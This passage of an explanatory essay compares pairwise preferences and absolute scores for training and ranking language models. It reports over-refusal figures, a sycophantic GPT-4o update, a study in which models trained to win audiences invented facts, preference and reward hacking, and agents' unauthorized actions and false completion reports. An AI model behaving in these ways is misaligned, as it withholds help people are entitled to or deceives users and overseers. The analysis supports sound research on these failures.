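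Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth could give partial credit, but its guidelines might still have scored "I don't know" below a fair answer with hallucinations. They argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't fix this as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. Their mathematical argument shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how many of a model's false answers it causes.

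They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. "I don't know" still scores 0, so answering is better only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The last column of the table shows the expected score from answering for a model that is 60 percent confident.

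| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence is above | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The paper gives the penalty for the 75 percent threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold, so that one model can answer boldly on some tests and cautiously on others. They say the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a mistake would do, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users.

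Pairwise comparison also sets a threshold for guessing, although nobody chooses it. Suppose raters can check the answers, and they prefer a right answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. A guess then beats "I don't know" only when it is right, so a model trained to win should guess whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. This corresponds to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, however much harm the mistake would do.

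The threshold is lower if raters can't always recognize a wrong answer. If they choose a wrong answer over "I don't know" 30 percent of the time, a guess that has probability p of being correct wins with probability p + 0.3 × (1 − p), which is above one half once p exceeds about 29 percent. If they do so half the time, a guess wins more often than not for any p above zero.

### A reward model that ranks abstention first

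Developers can also write a rule that decides when abstaining should win. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* for legal assistants that answer questions from retrieved documents. They paired each of 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, with several sets of passages, some with the passage needed to answer the question and some without it.

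Four language models responded to each question and set of passages. Another model then labeled each response separately, noting whether it attempted an answer and, if so, whether that answer was correct, complete and supported by the passages. Franzone and colleagues used a fixed rule to turn these labels into preference pairs. An attempted answer beat an abstention if the passages contained the necessary evidence; otherwise, an abstention beat any attempted answer, even a correct one.

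The rule discarded ties, leaving 1,220 preference pairs out of 3,600 comparisons. When the evidence was missing, it removed every comparison in which both models correctly abstained and every comparison in which both attempted an answer. The separate labels distinguish these two cases, but the preference pairs include neither.

Training on these pairs at first raised the share of test pairs that Ministral-8B, a small open model, ranked correctly only from 59.3 to 61.9 percent. Franzone and colleagues explain that abstentions are often much shorter than attempted answers, so length can interfere with learning which response the evidence supports. They rewrote abstentions and faulty answers to match the length of good answers and added preference pairs from fields other than law. After these changes, the trained model ranked 84.9 percent of the test pairs correctly.

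This shows that a reward model can learn from comparisons alone to favor abstention if the labels consistently follow such a rule. Franzone and colleagues tested only how well the model ranks existing responses, not whether an assistant trained with it would abstain at the right times. They also used language models to produce the labels and didn't have lawyers check them.

### The cost of a refusal

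If a developer always rewarded abstention over a doubtful answer, the model might decline too often, a problem called over-refusal. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a large Llama 3.1 model had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77 percent of the answerable questions.

Over-refusal also occurs when models decline for ethical reasons. In Pasch's Chatbot Arena data, 70 percent of ethical refusals were responses to prompts the moderation tool hadn't flagged, such as requests for lighthearted jokes or help cheating in a video game. The tool can miss harmful prompts, so some of these refusals may have been justified.

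Voting can also lead to over-refusal. Suppose the fasting diet would instead help 45 patients by 20 and harm the other 55 by only 1. Refusal would win the vote 55 to 45, even though the diet would help patients by 8.45 on average.

Refusals have drawbacks, so a refusal doesn't provide the fixed zero that comparisons lack, even though the user gets no answer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated one of these drawbacks from records of real conversations. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after refusals and after answers, using only prompts that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky.

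The records covered 15 models and provided 13 reasonably precise estimates. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. Continuing the conversation is an imperfect measure of value, because a user may leave satisfied or stay only to try again. Kireyev thinks one GPT-3.5 estimate was positive because some users persisted. The method also assumes that nothing else about the requests affected both the model's refusal and the user's decision to continue.

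The effect of a refusal also depends on where users can go next. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) modeled people's choices on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and found that proprietary models gave better responses than open ones but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky requests. A refused user may therefore get a worse answer from another model, and the refusal may prevent less harm than it seems to.

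The value of a refusal affects how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose good advice about the sweater is worth 8, bad advice is worth −7 and a refusal is worth a. Answering is better on average when

8p − 7(1 − p) > a, or p > (7 + a)/15.

If a refusal is worth 0, the same as no answer, the model should answer when it is more than 47 percent confident. If the refusal annoys the user and is worth −1, the threshold falls to 40 percent. If it sends the user to a dry cleaner and is worth 3, the threshold rises to 67 percent. To set the threshold, the developer has to know how the gain from a good answer and the loss from a bad one compare with the value of refusing.

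## What training and ranking for wins has done in practice

When a model trained or ranked by comparisons goes wrong, the cause may be the judge or the comparison format. A judge who likes long answers will favor them whether scoring responses out of ten or picking a winner. If the format is the cause, the problem should shrink when the same judge scores each response separately. Developers have rarely run that test, but the details of the best-known failures often show which cause is more likely.

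### Long answers and neat formatting

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3 percent of comparisons with its own usual responses when it was told to be verbose, but only 22.9 percent when it was told to be concise. To correct for this, they estimated how much the difference in length affects each verdict, then calculated what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. The corrected win rates ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

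Human voters can have similar biases. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction for answer length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and list items. Arena, as the site is now called, still adds such features to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁d₁ + … + γ₄d₄).

Each d is the difference between the two responses in one feature, and the votes determine the weights γ. If voters favor long answers, the length term accounts for those wins, so they don't raise the model's rating r. The correction can go too far when a longer answer wins because it contains more useful information.

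Voters' choices depend on more than whether an answer is right. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analyzed 135,634 votes cast on the site between April and July 2025. They had two language models mark the answers to 2,143 mathematics questions. Voters picked the correct answer 74 percent of the time when only one was correct, and they still picked a winner 56 percent of the time when both were. They also named a winner for 79 percent of the more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there", although the site offers a tie button.

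Judges can make the same kind of mistake when they score responses separately. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a fixed text that ignored the user's question and was written to manipulate the judge. It won 86.5 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, even with the length correction. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the judge grades each response separately.

The format can still magnify a small bias. Suppose two answers are equally good and a judge gives neat formatting an extra 0.3 points out of 10. If the judge is consistent and has to name a winner, the neatly formatted answer wins every time. Absolute scores don't prevent this if the developer discards the size of the difference. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, two responses in a group with rewards of 5 and 5.3 get advantages of −1 and +1.

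### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses.

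A thumbs-up rates a single response without comparing it to another, so the new reward was absolute. The more likely problem is that people enjoy reading agreement, whether or not it serves them later. Asking the same users to choose between two responses would probably have revealed the same bias.

Comparisons did influence the decision to release the update. OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the results suggested people liked the new one. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A different scoring format wouldn't have supplied the missing test. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes, so it can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

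### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Ranking models by votes gives developers a reason to look for the version that voters like best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and 243 models, and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the leaderboard.

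Choosing the highest of several scores rewards luck as well as quality. Suppose a company submits identical copies of a model and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the higher of two ratings will be about 6 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

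Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from the noise. The size of that benefit is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation the simulation assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that even this disappears as new votes arrive after the release.

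New votes remove the luck but not a real advantage in pleasing voters, such as the one Meta's Llama 4 entry had. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder, they also defended private testing as good if it helps models suit millions of people. Whether it is good again depends on how well the judges' votes reflect quality.

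An accuracy leaderboard would reward the same selection. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how large a lead must be to count as evidence if the developer may have tested other versions in private. The required lead is smaller when the versions are similar, because testing near-identical versions gives fewer chances of a high score by luck. In their examples, 27 related versions raise the required lead as much as 5 to 19 independent ones. They then checked 394 leads between neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by correct answers. Only three were statistically significant, even before any allowance for private testing. They had no evidence that developers had tested privately there, so their result shows only that the leaderboard is vulnerable to such selection.

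Singh and colleagues also found that companies with more entries and more battles collect more of the site's prompts and votes. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. When they raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show the same gain among human voters. Training on data that resembles a test can also raise scores on tests that don't compare responses.

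They also criticize the site for no longer showing 205 of the 243 models while officially listing only 47 as retired. Bradley–Terry ratings come from comparisons between models, so removing some models can break the chain of opponents that links two others. Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't have this problem, because one model's score doesn't change when another model is removed. If the prompts also change over time, the retired models' ratings reflect battles on prompts that the newer models never faced.

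### How the leaderboard works now

Arena still lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model and shares the results with them privately, according to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. When a model tested this way becomes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also promises in the policy to publish a list of retired models. It now shows each model's rank beside the best and worst ranks the model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores.

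Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat, voters favored the response on the left, a bias that exists only because they see two responses. They also favored models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Since May 2026, the rating formula has included a term for each bias.

Other changes add information that votes lack. In July 2026, the site introduced a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Arena had labeled over 2 million factual claims for it and gives accuracy a default weight of 25 percent. Users have to switch this ranking on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). For agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, Arena's *Product Changelog* lists an "Alignment Index" from October 2026. It measures unauthorized actions, false attribution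 and false reports of finished work, and an agent can do badly on these measures even if it did better than its rival.

### Moloch's Bargain

The experiment that seems to link competition most directly to deception is El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. The name refers to competitive success at the cost of alignment. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences in three markets:

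- In sales, the model wrote a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description.
- In elections, it wrote a campaign statement from a candidate's biography.
- On social media, it wrote a post about a news article.

The model wrote two messages for each source, with instructions to stay faithful to it. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each explained their thoughts and chose one message. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience had chosen, along with the reasoning that led to it. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

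El and Zou report that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. In elections, they report a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and a 16.3 percent increase in the promotion of harmful behavior.

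The gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model. Customers had to buy one of the two products, so total sales couldn't rise. The increases in deception are relative to rates that were often very low, and the table shows the underlying figures. Deception means misleading claims in the sales market and numbers that weren't in the source in the other two markets. GPT-4o checked for both.

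| Market | Model | Training method | Choices won | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
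| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
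| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The headline sales result combines two runs. The model that gained 6.3 points became only 5.7 percent more deceptive, while the 14.0 percent rise came from the model that gained 5.9 points. That rise, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, means about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks it flagged the same share before and after training. The headline election result also mixes runs, pairing Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

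The strongest evidence in the paper is Qwen's social media results, though they all come from one run. The share of posts with invented numbers nearly tripled, and all three checks gave almost the same result. But Llama invented fewer numbers after training in the same market, even though it became more popular. In sales, Qwen's misleading claims rose by more than half while its share of purchases hardly changed. Winning and deceiving are therefore less closely linked than the headline suggests.

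El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by traits such as age and income. Populism and misleading sales claims again rose on average, by 19.3 and 18.0 percent. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by 5.7 percent. They also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one written before training with text feedback and one after. People chose the pitch written after training in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, which is close to the simulated result. This supports the finding that training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't test whether deception was the cause.

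The study had no control group trained on absolute scores, so it can't show that competition caused the deception. Such a control might have produced similar results, because rejection fine-tuning keeps the better of two messages and discards the other. If each customer had rated both pitches out of ten and the model had imitated the one with the higher average, it would usually have learned from the same pitches. The training data would have differed mainly if the developer had also discarded pairs in which neither pitch reached a minimum score.

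The judge is a more likely cause. Audience members chose between the messages without seeing the source, so they couldn't tell that a "silicone" watch case was the model's invention. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a fault that comes more directly from the pairwise formula. For each pair, it minimizes

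−log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]),

where w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one, π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. The loss falls whenever w becomes more likely relative to l. This can happen while both become less likely, as long as l falls faster.

Suppose someone makes a dangerous request and both responses in the pair are refusals. With β set to 1, training could have this effect:

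| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 40% | 30% |
| Rejected refusal | 40% | 3% |
| Harmful answer | 20% | 67% |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The model is now ten times as likely to give the right refusal as the other response in the pair, so the loss has fallen. But the model gives the harmful answer two thirds of the time, and the formula doesn't penalize this because the harmful answer wasn't in the pair.

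A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so lowering the probability of one response tends to lower the probability of similar ones too. The lost probability shifts to other responses. If a developer could adjust the probability of each response separately, a small training step would always make the winning response more likely.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement and showed that it could make a model refuse less often. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Many of the training pairs contained two refusals, so lowering the probability of the rejected one often lowered the probability of the preferred one too.

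The result comes from plain DPO on small models of that time, and developers have ways to prevent it. Razin and colleagues reduced the problem by removing pairs whose responses the model represented very similarly. For Llama 3, Meta had already added a term to the DPO loss that directly rewards making the preferred response more likely. Developers can also sample and score new responses during training, which would expose the harmful answers as they became common.

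The format is partly responsible here, since the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. But a developer with these labels doesn't have to use that loss. They could train a reward model on the same comparisons and sample from the policy, which would give the harmful answer its own score, although that score might be wrong.

### Preference hacking

A policy can also exploit mistakes in the model that stands in for human raters. Researchers call this reward hacking when that model scores single responses and preference hacking when it compares two. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) attributes both to the limited set of responses the model learns from, which leaves its predictions unreliable for responses unlike those. Training then moves the policy toward responses the model overrates.

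The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is crude because it ignores how uncertain each prediction is. A pessimistic objective instead trains the policy against the least favorable reward or preference model that fits the data reasonably well. With reward models, a response unlike anything in the data gets a low worst-case score, so the policy avoids it.

In the preference game, plain pessimism can have the opposite effect. Suppose the data show that response A always beats B, but nobody has compared either with C. Let the policy give C with probability q and A the rest of the time. A might always lose to C, in which case an opponent that plays C limits the policy's win rate to q/2. It is just as possible that C always loses to A, in which case an opponent that plays A limits it to (1 − q)/2. The policy's guaranteed win rate is the smaller of the two, which is highest when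 q is one half, so the cautious policy gives an untested response half the time.

This failure comes from the game itself, because the opponent may choose C and the policy has to defend against it. Gupta and colleagues fix this by limiting the opponent to responses that the data cover well. The opponent can then play only A or B, and the policy always gives A. The policy's guarantee now holds only against rivals limited to well-covered responses.

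They turned this idea into two training methods, one for preference models and one for reward models, and tested them on summarization and a helpful assistant. Both kept improving, while conventional methods declined when the penalty was too weak. An earlier method that solved the preference game without pessimism did worse on summarization. On the assistant task it won about as often, but its responses were much longer and odder. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged all of these comparisons, so any bias it has could affect the results. Still, reward models needed the same remedy, which suggests that most preference hacking doesn't come from the constant-sum form.

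### Absolute scores go wrong too

Arena's newer measures show that a score can reward the wrong thing even without an opponent. Arena's agent ranking used to measure "steerability" by whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user's correction. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, and a model that made none earned nothing. In September 2026, Arena changed the formula to count every turn it could judge. Two weeks later, it corrected a similar flaw in its score for recovering from failed commands, which had given no credit to models whose commands never failed.

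Defenders of comparison can add that many requests have no answer key. Singh and colleagues criticize Chatbot Arena but credit it with covering open-ended questions that multiple-choice tests miss and with getting new ones every day. Votes also contain information about quality. In the mathematics data Jung and colleagues studied, voters' preferences correlated with correctness at 0.71. This supports using win rates against a fixed opponent to track progress, especially if the developer checks separately for errors that voters tend to miss.

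### An experiment to separate the causes

A clearer test would vary the judge and the format independently, and El and Zou's social media task would suit it well. Half of the simulated readers would see only the posts, and the other half would also get the news article and instructions to check the posts against it. Within each half, some readers would choose between two posts and others would rate each post from 0 to 10. Everything else would stay the same, including the starting model, the number of posts, the training algorithm and how far training moves the model.

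If invented numbers increased only when readers lacked the article, whether they chose between posts or rated them, the judge would be the cause. If the numbers increased only when readers chose between posts, with or without the article, the format would be the cause. If choosing increased them more than rating did, but only among readers without the article, that would suggest the format magnifies the judge's mistakes.

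The training algorithm should use the size of the ratings, because an algorithm that keeps only the better post would make the two formats nearly identical. The posts should also be independent of each other, so that spite can't affect the result. Another group of readers could have the option to like neither post, which would test whether a minimum standard helps.

A researcher would also need far fewer messages to detect a rise in deception on the social media task than on the sales task. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, the headline sales result, would require about 36,000 pitches from each model. For a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, as in Qwen's social media posts, about 500 posts from each model would be enough. Each condition would also need several training runs, since two models trained the same way can differ by chance.

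## Whether people can judge single responses reliably

Testing whether the judge or the format causes deception would require some readers to rate posts from 0 to 10. Prices, pass-or-fail labels and minimum standards also require people to judge how good a response is, not just which of two is better. Defenders of comparison object that people may not be able to do this consistently. One rater gives the two good sweater responses 8 and 7, a stricter one gives them 5 and 4, and either may score them differently next month.

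### Why researchers chose comparisons

Early systems that learned from people often used numerical rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the alternative to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning from qualitative feedback, such as which of two behaviors is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers chose this format mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

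The experiment comparing scores with comparisons used a program that knew the true rewards instead of human judges. On the robotics tasks, a network learned much better from the program's comparisons than from its scores, probably because the scores varied widely in size. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better. The program made no mistakes, so the experiment tested how easily a network learns from each format without testing how reliably people judge.

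*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes problems that arose when labelers rated text from 1 to 10. Good labelers often ranked texts similarly but used different parts of the scale. When many scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as labelers got used to the model's changing output. If the text improves and labelers raise their standards equally fast, the average score stays the same, much as a policy's win rate against itself stays at one half.

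The researchers switched to asking which of four texts was best, but labelers still disagreed often. Two labelers picked the same text 38 percent of the time for sentiment and 46 percent for summaries, while random choices would match 25 percent of the time. Two of the researchers agreed about 61 percent of the time on both tasks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs of summaries and detailed instructions. Its labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

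Comparisons can also drift if labelers gradually change what they look for. To detect this, the summarization team included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches, and found that labelers' preference between them stayed about constant. Developers who use ratings could run a similar check by adding the same few responses to every batch.

### How much raters agree

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) measured how well raters agreed in both formats on the same 800 translations. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen chose between pairs. The table shows Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

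| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, adjusted for use of the scale | 0.28 | No equivalent |
| Same, without inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Same, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Raters seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Agreement between raters was about equal for the two formats at first, then higher for ratings after Kreutzer and colleagues adjusted the scores and dropped inconsistent raters. Dropping raters left only eight people in one group and five in the other, so this is weak evidence that ratings are better. But the study does not support the view that comparisons are far more reliable.

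The adjustment subtracts each rater's average score and divides by that rater's standard deviation, so it can remove real differences in quality along with differences in strictness. Ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 2 for useless translations get the same adjusted scores as ratings of 4, 4, 5 and 5 for excellent ones. A developer can avoid this by having all raters score some of the same responses and estimating each rater's strictness from those scores alone.

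Ratings from these students were reliable enough that learning from them improved a translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. An earlier attempt with 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shop had failed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites that attempt as an example of feedback so noisy that it can prevent learning completely.

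Comparisons did better than numerical estimates in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014). The researchers gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, who either estimated a number for each item or picked the item with the larger number from each pair. So that the two methods could be judged the same way, the researchers turned the estimates into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had received the larger number. Five of the tasks had right answers.

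| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% |

People evidently don't compare two circles by estimating each area and then comparing the estimates. But comparing had a smaller advantage over scoring in the two tasks without right answers, which are closer to judging responses. People disagreed about advertising taglines 29 percent of the time when comparing and 31 percent when scoring, and about search results 22 percent of the time when comparing and 27 percent when scoring.

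Comparing items also took 27 to 73 percent as long as scoring them, partly because one comparison covers two items. If each comparison replaced two scores, a single comparison took longer than a single score in three of the seven tasks.

A score also contains more information than a choice, so the format with fewer errors per answer isn't necessarily better. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah and colleagues prove that, with d items and n answers, the error in the estimated qualities scales as d/n for both formats. They conclude that the better format depends only on the noise in each and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or answers. Their analysis of comparisons assumes that the qualities sum to zero, because comparisons can't reveal the average quality. A developer can therefore use the result to judge which format better recovers the differences between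 responses, but not which better recovers their overall level of quality.

Averaging several ratings reduces the noise. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found that a single reviewer's score at ICLR, a machine learning conference, had a reliability of 0.327, meaning that about a third of the variation came from real differences between papers as reviewers saw them. The average of k independent scores has a reliability of

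0.327k / (1 + 0.327(k − 1)).

This gives 0.66 for the four reviewers a paper typically has and 0.80 for about eight. Adding reviewers doesn't reduce a bias they all share.

### Judging one option alone or two together

The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that people can prefer one option when they see the two separately and the other when they see them together. Participants imagined they were music students shopping for a used music dictionary and stated the most they would pay. Some saw one dictionary, and others saw both.

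| Dictionary | Entries | Condition | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| B | 20,000 | Torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Participants who saw only one dictionary therefore relied on the cover. Those who saw both could tell that the torn one had twice as many entries, which matters more for looking things up. Hsee called these separate and joint evaluation. Both groups named a price, so the reversal came from whether they saw one dictionary or two, not from the type of answer they gave.

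Raters who see a single response have difficulty noticing what it leaves out. They may not notice that advice about washing a sweater lacks a warning about hot water until they see another response that includes one. In such cases, comparing responses corrects a mistake that raters would make if they judged each response alone.

But most users read only one response, so raters comparing two may notice differences that would never matter to those users. Hsee and Jiao Zhang later called this distinction bias, in which people comparing two options overestimate how much the difference will affect them once they have only one. For example, raters might choose a response for its slightly warmer tone even if the tone doesn't make it more useful. Joint evaluation is better for revealing important omissions, but separate evaluation is closer to the user's experience.

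### Single scores and comparisons by model judges

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features change the verdicts of language models used as judges. They recorded which of two responses each of four open models preferred. Another model, told to leave the facts unchanged, then rewrote the losing response to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35 percent of the verdicts when the judges compared the responses directly, but only 9 percent when they scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 7.

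Insensitivity alone doesn't explain why the separate scores were stable. A judge that gave every response a 5 would never reverse a verdict, and the judges did give identical scores to 85 to 93 percent of pairs that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, while direct comparisons produced ties in only 2 to 7 percent. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested responses that broke one, two or three of the instructions. Separate scores and direct comparisons both usually identified the better response at first. When the worse one was made more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

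Repeated comparisons of the same responses can also give different results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of strong responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts on a pair disagreed with its majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 comparisons to have a 95 percent chance of matching the result of all 50. The order of the responses varied, so a bias toward whichever came first may explain some of the reversals. When the judges scored the responses separately, the two sets of responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate a negligible difference, though scores so near the top of the scale leave little room for a real difference to appear.

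Separate scores can be too coarse for choosing a response. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measures how much of the possible improvement over a random pick a judge achieves. When choosing between two responses, GPT-5 achieved 21.1 percent by scoring them separately and 61.2 percent by comparing them directly. The test included some easy pairs, which raised the overall results, and according to the paper, comparisons don't always help as much when choosing among four responses.

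In the same paper, about 74 percent of the variation in GPT-5's separate scores was between prompts, and only 26 percent was between responses to the same prompt. The scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt. They were therefore better for identifying which prompts got poor responses than for picking the best response to one prompt.

Huang and Zhou similarly distinguished ranking papers from scoring them at the right level. They had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 ICLR submissions from their titles and abstracts, either by rating each from 1 to 10 or by comparing pairs and calculating Elo ratings. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well, correlating at 0.42 and 0.41 with reviewers' scores. But 97 percent of the individual ratings were between 6 and 8, even though the prompt described what each range of scores meant. With a cutoff of 6 for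 acceptance, the individual ratings rejected only 4.3 percent of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the Elo ratings rejected 66.4 percent.

This doesn't mean that comparisons had found the standard, because Huang and Zhou had stretched the Elo ratings so that the worst paper got 1 and the best got 10. The ratings would have spanned that range even if every paper were excellent. When Huang and Zhou then moved each method's threshold so that it rejected the correct share of all 11,513 scored submissions, the separate ratings now agreed slightly better with reviewers than Elo did (0.112 against 0.079, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The separate ratings also needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. Bunched ratings can therefore be useful if a developer knows where to put the threshold. The researchers knew the true rejection rate, but a real system would have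 to estimate it.

### When every response passes

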